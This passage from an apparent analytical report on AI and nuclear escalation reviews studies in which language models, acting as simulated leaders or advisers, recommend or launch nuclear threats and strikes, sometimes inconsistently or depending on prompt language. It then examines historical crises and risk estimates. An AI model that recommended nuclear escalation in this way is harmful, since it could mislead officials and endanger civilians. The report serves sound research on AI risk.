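Press reports widely repeated the claim that language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated games. That claim probably overstates what happened. In one place, Payne's paper gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. In another, it gives the same figure as the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning any action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike.

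The second category also includes more than strikes, because two of the actions above that level are threats. A model that threatened to destroy its opponent's cities without firing anything would count as having used tactical nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, and a game that reached one level also counts towards all the lower ones. Each model has 14 games, because Payne counts a model's game against itself twice, once for each side.

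| Level reached | What counts | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Any nuclear-level action, including alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | Limited strikes, plus everything below in this table | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | Threats against cities, final warnings, all-out war | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | Attack on the capital and cities | 0% | 7% | 14% |

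Payne mentions three occasions on which a model made a strategic threat although neither side had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games, and neither side used a nuclear weapon later in them, nuclear strikes took place in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, which would still be very high. But most of these strikes were limited, and all-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by choice.

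### 380,000 answers to nuclear questions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and whether the text contained extra sentences about the danger. They put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

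In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. A model choosing at random would have recommended it 20 per cent of the time.

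The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent. An officer who asked such a model once could get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war without knowing that it might recommend a non-nuclear option if asked again.

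Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model. It recommended nuclear use in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added text saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. The added text increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

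Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since their nuclear policies differ. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But military staff who used such a model to predict an enemy's actions might get a more alarming forecast for some countries than the evidence justified. The benchmark measured recommendations, not forecasts, so it does not test this directly.

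### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a question could change the answer. He gave nine models a scenario about two fictional countries competing for a resource. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, which could win immediately by launching them, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

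In one version, the model's country was already winning comfortably, so it had no need to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English trials and none of the Japanese ones. Its figures rose to 93 and 17 per cent when the two countries were level, and to 97 and 90 per cent when its country would lose without an attack. When the attack was unnecessary, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of the English trials and 13 per cent of the Japanese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most trials whatever the language.

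Each of these percentages comes from only 30 trials, so the true rate could be up to about 10 per cent even where the result was zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had also translated the prompts, and a translation can change more than the language. Touchent therefore ran a further test with Claude Sonnet, keeping the prompt in English but telling the model to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese.

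That result supports his view that the language of reasoning matters more than the language of the question. But in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of trials when given the same English prompt and no instruction about how to reason. Telling it to write its analysis in English raised that to 93 per cent. The instruction contained no information about the crisis, yet it changed the result as much as the switch to Japanese did.

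Moral language in the models' explanations may offer a clue. In the English trials where Claude Sonnet did not need to attack, it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning included such language and in 11 of the 17 where the language was absent. Touchent found moral language more often in Japanese and suggests that the training text may reflect memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is plausible but remains a guess, because he could not inspect that text.

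### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

The same model's readiness to use nuclear weapons can vary widely between tests. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but launched in at least 93 per cent of trials in every language and scenario Touchent tested. In Payne's open-ended games, it was so restrained that it lost every time against other models. The experimental setups differed in ways other than the scenario, but quoting any of these results as GPT-5.2's tendency to start a nuclear war would make little sense.

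Part of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues comes from what they counted. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47 per cent.

A rate that looks reassuring for a single answer can therefore become alarming in a long crisis.

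The objective given to AI players also seems to affect whether they escalate. Dustin League and William Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a small test in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could make any move and set their own goals. They avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations, and they avoided it again after one country received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

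Other researchers blame the text that models learn from, which contains more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises ended peacefully. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Their game, unlike Payne's, left the goals open and allowed free moves, and they do not know which change mattered. They propose several hundred runs with a single model, varying one feature at a time. That experiment would be cheap and should be done before anyone draws strong conclusions about whether models are naturally aggressive.

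Lists of options can also leave out what a model or a person would really do. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. Many of the alternatives they proposed combined several listed options or attached conditions to them. Real diplomacy consists largely of such conditional offers. Payne's models could announce conditions but still had to choose one of 30 listed actions.

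Models may also be repeating history more than analysing a crisis. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. The leaders in Payne's simulations resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, so his models may have drawn on Cold War history in their training data. That cannot fully explain their behaviour, because the real crises ended without nuclear use and the three models behaved differently in the same roles.

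Fictional stakes distort human games too, because players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson note that war games push people towards action. A fair test would therefore compare models with people in the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Payne's tournament, the benchmark and the Japanese study include no human players, so there is no way to tell whether a 20 per cent rate of nuclear threats is higher or lower than a group of experts would produce.

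There is no public evidence that any state gives a language model the role it had in these simulations, and Singer doubts that any leader would delegate such a decision. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results therefore do not measure the chance that a nuclear crisis will end in war.

### What the tests can show about advisers

Giving advice is a more realistic use of language models, and for that use, how much the answers vary matters more than the average rate of escalation. Suppose five officers put the same question to a model, and one of them receives a recommendation to threaten nuclear use. If that officer briefs the president, the other four answers have no influence. A staff could reduce this danger by running each question many times, changing the order of the options, and showing leaders how much the answers vary. It could also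 ask the question with and without a deadline, since Payne's results suggest that a model's restraint may depend on whether there is one.

A set of varied answers would not reveal a bias they all share. Jensen and colleagues found that models suggested nuclear threats far more readily than nuclear use. A leader who repeatedly saw such threats listed as options might come to see them as normal. Comparing models from several companies would help only if the models did not share this bias.

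Simulations can also show how two models interact, which tests of a single model cannot. Payne ran the same scenario, a test of a country's commitment to its allies, with different pairs of models. Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a military base in 19 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. How strongly two models escalate each other seems to depend on the pair, so a government that tested its model only against copies of itself could badly misjudge how a crisis with a different model would escalate.

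Models also made wrong predictions about opponents that had behaved consistently for long periods. In the game in which GPT-5.2 chose several limited nuclear strikes and the accident rule turned them into all-out war, Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. Two governments' advisory systems could make the same mistake if each learned the other side's habits in peacetime and those habits changed in a crisis.

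None of the language-model studies tests the speed of a flash war. Each simulation moves on only after both sides have acted, however long that takes. The studies also leave out the person who would receive a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models make decisions together. A more useful experiment would give experienced officials ten minutes to respond to a crisis, some with a model's recommendation and some without, and some of the recommendations would be deliberately wrong. This would measure how often bad advice changes a human decision, which matters more for nuclear risk than how a model acts in the role of president.

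## How do human-driven crises come close to nuclear war?

People brought the nuclear crises since 1945 close to nuclear use, and they usually had hours or days to change their minds. No leader in those crises is known to have taken advice from a language model.

### Four ways people raise the risk

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a leader who does not want nuclear war might still move towards one. He argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an outright threat to start a suicidal war is hard to believe, but a leader can credibly take steps that might lead to war by accident. In a later book, he compared the two sides to climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, and the one who can bear the risk for longer prevails.

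This kind of bargaining depends on leaders being able to judge and limit the risk. Suppose each exchange of fire carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, and a leader is willing to accept one exchange before reconsidering. If automated weapons complete 24 exchanges before anyone can stop them, as they would in six minutes of fifteen-second rounds, the risk becomes

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21, or 21 per cent.

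Misperception can add to the danger. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They also tend to think the other government is more united and better organised than it is, so they may mistake a pilot's error for deliberate policy.

Domestic pressure makes it politically damaging for a leader to back down. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned that he would not accept offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that they were there, congressional elections were three weeks away.

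Subordinates can also act on their own. During the Cuban missile crisis, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told his military chiefs to avoid any visible step that might alarm Moscow. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House, describes conflicting accounts of what happened next. In some, the head of Bomber Command put nuclear forces on higher alert without ministers fully knowing, while in others he stayed within his authority and kept in touch with the Ministry of Defence.

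### Cuba: the first week

Kennedy saw photographs of the Soviet missile sites on 16 October 1962. That day, most of his advisers favoured air strikes, and he leaned towards them too. By 22 October he had chosen a naval blockade.

The week mattered because American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet forces in Cuba. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops there, several times the American estimate, and dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion. The air force also could not promise to destroy every missile.

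Better software might have helped find the missiles earlier, giving Kennedy more time before they were ready to fire, and it might have found more of the troops. But if software had produced a complete strike plan on the first afternoon, the plan would have arrived when his advisers were most eager to attack.

### The two U-2s

On 27 October, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals had ordered the attack without Moscow's approval, after failing to reach their commander in Cuba. Some of Kennedy's advisers made the mistake Jervis described and took the attack as a sign that Moscow had decided to escalate.

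The advisers had agreed a few days earlier that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. Much like an automated response, the plan had a trigger and an action chosen in advance. When the Soviets did shoot one down, Kennedy decided to wait. If software had carried out the plan, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers that afternoon.

The same day, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had been collecting air samples near the North Pole when the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. Lewis and colleagues write that an unidentified voice then radioed him directions that would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. He became suspicious, heard Russian music on the radio and turned for home.

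Soviet fighters chased the U-2 pilot for 300 miles. Two American F-102 fighters took off to escort him back, carrying air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads because of the heightened alert. Each fighter's sole pilot could physically fire a nuclear missile without anyone else's help. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not hear that the U-2 was missing until about an hour and forty minutes after it entered Soviet airspace.

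The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to Kennedy that "an intruding American plane could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber". Satellite navigation would probably have prevented the incident, and a faster report could have let Washington warn Moscow while the plane was still in the air. Automated fighters with permission to fire would have made the incident more dangerous, especially if the two sides' aircraft had met.

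### What happened on B-59?

American ships were also hunting four Soviet submarines that carried nuclear torpedoes. Lewis and colleagues say each submarine had three of these torpedoes, but the National Security Archive says each had one, and a Soviet planning document from September 1962 supports the lower number.

*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) contains the best-known account of the submarine B-59, by Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intercept team. In Orlov's account, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the submarine to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, was out of contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun. He shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" He then consulted two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

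In a 1997 talk, which the naval think tank CIMSEC reprinted as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov said that after the submarine surfaced, Savitsky came up into blinding searchlights while American aircraft fired past it. He said a captain in that position might have dived at once, and nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or near it. He did not say that anyone had considered using a nuclear weapon, or mention his own part in the decision.

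Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a more dramatic version in 2012. According to him, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov was not on B-59, and the crew members who supported parts of the story did not see what happened on the conning tower. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, compares three of their accounts and finds that in all three, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still underwater. The accounts therefore disagree about when the danger came. The submarine commanders also kept the incident secret for decades. It is fairly clear that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo, but not how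 close. He would also have needed the other senior officers to agree before firing it.

The United States had told Moscow that it would use practice depth charges, but the message did not reach the submarines. A better communications link would have helped. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway gave people time to think, whereas software that identified the explosions and gunfire as an attack and fired back could have started a nuclear war.

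An electronic lock that needed a code from Moscow would also have stopped Savitsky from using the torpedo, whatever he believed. Kennedy had ordered similar locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe that June.

The crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The secrecy protected him from criticism at home and among NATO allies. None of the language models in Payne's simulated crises made a concession of this kind.

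### How alarmed were Soviet leaders by Able Archer 83?

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with Moscow were very poor, and the Soviet Union feared the American Pershing II missiles about to arrive in Europe.

Lewis and colleagues count it as a case of near nuclear use. They point out that the KGB sent cables to London claiming that American bases were on alert. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their own alert, and there are indications that the chief of the Soviet General Staff moved to a wartime bunker. British defence intelligence later judged the Soviet reaction "unprecedented". A secret 1990 review for the American president also took the danger seriously.

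The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses archives from former Soviet allies and interviews with officials to argue that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack. Similar exercises took place every year. East German officers knew the scenario in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then a member, later said the exercise had never come up there.

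Miles also corrects details that made the exercise sound more threatening. He finds no evidence for Lewis and colleagues' claim that Margaret Thatcher took part, and her diary was full of other meetings.

Miles has the better evidence about Soviet leaders, although the most important Soviet military records are still closed. But even if his argument is right, the higher alert in Eastern Europe could have been dangerous. Officers may have thought an attack was very unlikely and still taken precautions, which the other side could then have mistaken for preparations to attack.

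The American response therefore matters even if Miles is right. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes how Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert and decided not to respond. If software had automatically raised American forces' alert level to match, Soviet officers would have seen a real American alert during an exercise that imitated the start of a nuclear war.

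The Soviet Union was also trying to automate its political warning through RYaN, a project meant to use computers to detect preparations for a surprise attack. The indicators included unusually full car parks in Washington, blood drives and mass slaughter of livestock. According to Miles, the project was still in development in 1983, and its final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, thought the government should distrust such a system because American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks. A finished version that leaders trusted could have been dangerous during Able Archer, since the exercise was designed to resemble preparations for nuclear war.

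### India's stray missile

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres over Pakistani territory in less than four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance but later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. It did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan and took two days to admit publicly what had happened.

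Pakistan did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported that Pakistani forces had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. Pakistan had good reasons for doubt. A real attack would hardly consist of one missile that did not explode, and the two countries had renewed a ceasefire along their disputed border the year before.

An automated Pakistani response could have launched a missile at India before the Indian one landed. Pakistan did not need the few minutes this would have saved, and it would have acted without its best evidence, the harmless crash. An automatic warning from India would have been useful, though. The launcher's computers could have detected an unauthorised launch and alerted both militaries within seconds, and a human could have explained it later.

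Pakistan would have found the same accident much harder to dismiss three years later, when India was deliberately firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases.

### The four-day war of May 2025

An attack on 22 April 2025 killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising it, and Pakistan denied this. Public anger in India made a military response very likely, but the government took two weeks to prepare one. The war that followed lasted 88 hours, according to *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026).

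India struck what it called militant camps on 7 May, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft. Drones then dominated the fighting for two days. On 10 May, India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases, Pakistan attacked bases in India, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

One of the Indian targets was Nur Khan, an air base near the headquarters of the organisation that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The strike particularly worried American officials, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. It illustrates the danger of entanglement, because India had a conventional reason to attack a major air base but Pakistan could have seen a threat to its nuclear command.

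The other disputed target was Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly has nuclear facilities. Social media users claimed that India had struck them. The War Zone's *Claims Swirls As India And Pakistan Assess Results Of Latest Conflict* (2025) reports that an Indian air marshal, A. K. Bharti, denied it. According to The Wire's *No Radiation Leak or Release From Any Nuclear Facility in Pakistan*, the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak at any Pakistani nuclear facility, which rules out a serious release but not a strike nearby.

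In the Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure, and claims that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. Public evidence supports a strike near a nuclear headquarters, but not the claims that India meant to hit nuclear infrastructure or that autonomous weapons chose the target.

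Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said later that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear. He said this while crediting President Trump with ending the war, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. Pakistan also did not have to respond before the missile landed, because one missile could not have destroyed its nuclear forces.

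Pakistan appears to have used nuclear risk for bargaining too. On 10 May, its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned. Schelling would have seen this as a way to frighten the other side and outside governments without making a direct threat.

### Did the drones make it worse?

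India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones over the border in one night, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down dozens of Indian ones. Some of the Indian drones were Israeli-made Harops, which can circle until they detect a radar and then dive into it. A radar that switches on to look for a Harop can give away its own position. This kind of exchange is close to a fight between machines, but nobody has published evidence that it set off a chain of automated attacks.

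Drones may have slowed the escalation at first. They let both governments retaliate without risking pilots, and the war games in the previous section suggest that people respond with more restraint when they lose a drone. But drones can also make it easier to keep fighting. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* concludes that nuclear weapons still limited the war, but that the new, cheaper weapons may be more destabilising. The fighting escalated from drones to missile attacks on air bases after two days, which gave political leaders enough time to decide on that step.

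Accounts also differ on what ended the war. Trump claimed that without American efforts, it "would have been a nuclear war", and *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) argues that he had a point about how serious the fighting was. India says it negotiated directly with Pakistan. American officials did make calls, and a call between the two countries' military operations chiefs settled the ceasefire. Both accounts could be partly true, since outside pressure can persuade two governments to make a direct deal.

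Another explanation, which BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) bases on the British think tank's earlier work, is that India and Pakistan have usually ended their crises because each trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear use. Automated attacks could damage that trust if one side could no longer tell whether the other meant to stop. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) warns that false information still obscures much of what happened in the 2025 crisis, so it is hard to tell how close that trust came to breaking.

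### How these crises differ from technical alarms

The table compares the human-driven cases and the stray missile with the false alarms at NORAD and the one that Stanislav Petrov rejected.

| Case | Who wanted escalation? | How long did it last? | What stopped it? | Did machine speed matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Both governments took risks to bargain; some advisers wanted air strikes | 13 days | Restraint and concessions | No, but faster responses would have been dangerous |
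| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Nobody | Minutes | Other sensors showed no attack | It spread the false data quickly |
| Petrov, 1983 | Nobody | Minutes | His doubt, then radar | It shortened the time to check |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Nobody | 5 days | The exercise ended; Perroots did not respond | No |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Nobody | Minutes in flight, then days of uncertainty | Pakistan held back | The missile landed before leaders could confer |
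| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Both governments, within limits | 88 hours | American calls and a direct agreement | No public evidence that it did |

Better warning software would help more with false alarms than with a political crisis like the one over Cuba. A false alarm usually ends when someone finds evidence that there is no attack, such as an empty radar screen. Leaders have to decide how to end a political crisis, and Kennedy could not have learned from any sensor what Khrushchev would accept.

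The two kinds of danger can also combine, since a false alarm is easier to believe during a crisis.

### How does a case get onto the list?

Lewis and colleagues list 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. They attribute five wholly or partly to an escalating conflict and three to technical or computer faults. A ninth is the false alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. The other four involve miscommunication, espionage, a misread exercise and the failed Soviet coup of 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his nuclear briefcase.

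The list was meant to cover cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use and human judgement helped prevent it. It leaves out accidents with the weapons themselves, and it leaves out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because that was attributed to deliberate manoeuvring. Choosing cases this way will make human judgement look important. Nor do the numbers show that conflict is responsible for five-thirteenths of the danger.

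Secrecy also affects the list. The United States and Britain have released more records than most nuclear states. The list includes no reported case in China, but this does not show that China is safer.

Small changes in the criteria can change the total. A later Chatham House list, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), has 12 cases. In a chapter published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Bennett counts 12 cases in which leaders used or may have considered using nuclear weapons and, separately, 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonations. Adding these lists together would mix very different events and count some twice.

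### Is the conflict or the speed more dangerous?

One reading of these cases is that political conflict causes most of the danger and machines add little. Governments chose to put missiles in Cuba, blockade the island and bomb air bases in Pakistan. The BrahMos accident had no military consequences because neither India nor Pakistan wanted a war at the time. On this view, a government's hostility matters more than the speed of its computers, and settling the dispute over Kashmir would do more good than a treaty that limits military software.

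The other reading is that human delay often kept a crisis from getting worse. Kennedy had six days to move away from air strikes and could put off the retaliation his advisers had agreed on. Savitsky's colleagues needed only a few minutes to calm him down. Perroots did nothing, though the reflexive response would have been to match the Soviet alert. Automation that removed these delays would do the most harm during a serious conflict, when people have the strongest reasons to fire.

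These readings are compatible because conflict creates more incidents and makes each one harder to dismiss, while speed reduces the chance that someone will stop the response. Losing a little time, which hardly matters in peacetime, could therefore matter a great deal during a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

But delay does not always help. During Brasstacks, a huge Indian military exercise near Pakistan in 1986 and 1987, India's military leaders debated Pakistan's troop movements for two weeks before telling their prime minister about them, according to Lewis and colleagues. Faster information would have helped, as it would have on B-59. A government could use software to deliver information sooner while still requiring people to approve any attack.

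That separation is easier to design than to maintain. If McNamara had learned immediately that Maultsby was over the Soviet Union, he would have had another hour and forty minutes to warn Moscow, but his generals could also have used that time to press for a military response.

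## How much could automation add to the yearly chance of nuclear war?

All of those crises ended without a nuclear attack, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both a risk of 1 per cent a year and one a hundred times smaller. How much automation adds is even harder to estimate. With the illustrative inputs below, automation adds less risk than a modest rise in the number of crises would. This result assumes that the checks on false alarms still work during a crisis.

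### What do 81 years without a nuclear attack show?

If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 3.7 per cent every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been

0.963⁸¹ ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been constant and above 3.7 per cent, the chance of avoiding one so far would have been less than one in 20. This makes 3.7 per cent the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence.

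Much lower risks also fit the record. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear attack would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent a year it would have been 99 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure. The difference matters because at 1 per cent a year, as the retired Stanford engineer Martin Hellman points out, a child born today would probably experience a nuclear war. Over 85 years, the chance would be about 57 per cent.

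The risk has almost certainly varied. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, and nine states have them now. The danger was also much greater in October 1962 than in an ordinary month. If most of the risk comes from crises, it makes more sense to count crises than years, and there have been few crises. Even if there had been five as dangerous as the one over Cuba, all without nuclear use, that would rule out only a chance of nuclear use above 45 per cent per crisis. Most of the 81 years also passed before armed forces used machine learning for warning or targeting, so the record contains little evidence about AI.

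### Hellman's estimate from one crisis

Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, split the path to nuclear war into four steps and considered only crises involving Cuba. He found three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, a rate of 6 per cent a year. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), these were the American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of the second step, in which such an event leads to a major crisis, at 33 per cent. He put the chance of the third step, in which the crisis leads to nuclear use, at 10 to 50 per cent.

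Together, those three steps give a 0.2 to 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear use. Hellman estimated the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent, which implies that he thought 10 to 50 per cent of nuclear uses would escalate to one.

The method is easy to follow, but its second and third steps both rely mainly on the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman also thinks the risk from all causes is higher, around 1 per cent a year. In *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, a post for the Federation of American Scientists, he supports this by asking people how long nuclear deterrence can last. Almost everyone thinks that 10 years is too short and 1,000 years too long, which leaves 100 years, or about 1 per cent a year. These intuitions might be the same whatever the true risk was.

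Estimates for the war in Ukraine differ even more. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), Hellman compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years and the wartime risk to playing it once a year. With a six-chamber gun, the risk would rise from about 1 per cent a year to 17 per cent. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, professional forecasters recruited by the prediction platform put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent.

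### A fault tree for false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons because of a false warning. The paper calls this inadvertent war, but it is accidental under SIPRI's definitions. The estimate used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model multiplies the chances of failures that must happen together, then adds the chances of the alternative combinations. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler ran it 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

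They took the number of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983 and part of their crisis estimate from Hellman. They had almost no evidence about how likely a leader would be to launch. No leader is known to have faced a full attack warning during a crisis, so they treated every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calm periods they had one case, Yeltsin's in 1995, and their formula gives an average of one in three. Both averages mainly reflect the lack of evidence, and they probably make the risk look too high.

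The model gives a mean risk of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a false warning in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent. These figures come from a preprint, and the final version differs in places. Barrett and his co-authors advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific figures. They also note that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, so the true risk could be higher.

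In the model, cutting the number of false alarms, as better sensors might do, reduced the risk by a smaller proportion. Each serious alarm that officers catch is evidence that they will catch the next one, so fewer past alarms mean less evidence that the checks work.

### What do experts and forecasters think?

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters.

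They also asked about smaller events before 2030, including a nuclear attack by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack. Experts gave this a 1.3 per cent chance and superforecasters 0.1 per cent. The table converts the estimates to yearly figures, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Outcome | Chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, median | American or Russian launch on a false warning | 0.9% |
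| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear attack by a state that wrongly thinks it is under attack | 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 0.02% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 0.05% |

The superforecasters' estimate for false warnings covers every country, yet it is about a fiftieth of the fault tree's median. The superforecasters may be closer to the truth, since the fault tree assumes that leaders are quite likely to launch. But most evidence of forecasters' skill comes from questions that look one to six months ahead, not twenty years.

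Experts also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of them put the chance of 10 million deaths by 2045 at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 per cent or more. Discussion might not narrow such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of debate in a tournament about threats to humanity barely changed the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters.

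### How much of the risk do they attribute to AI?

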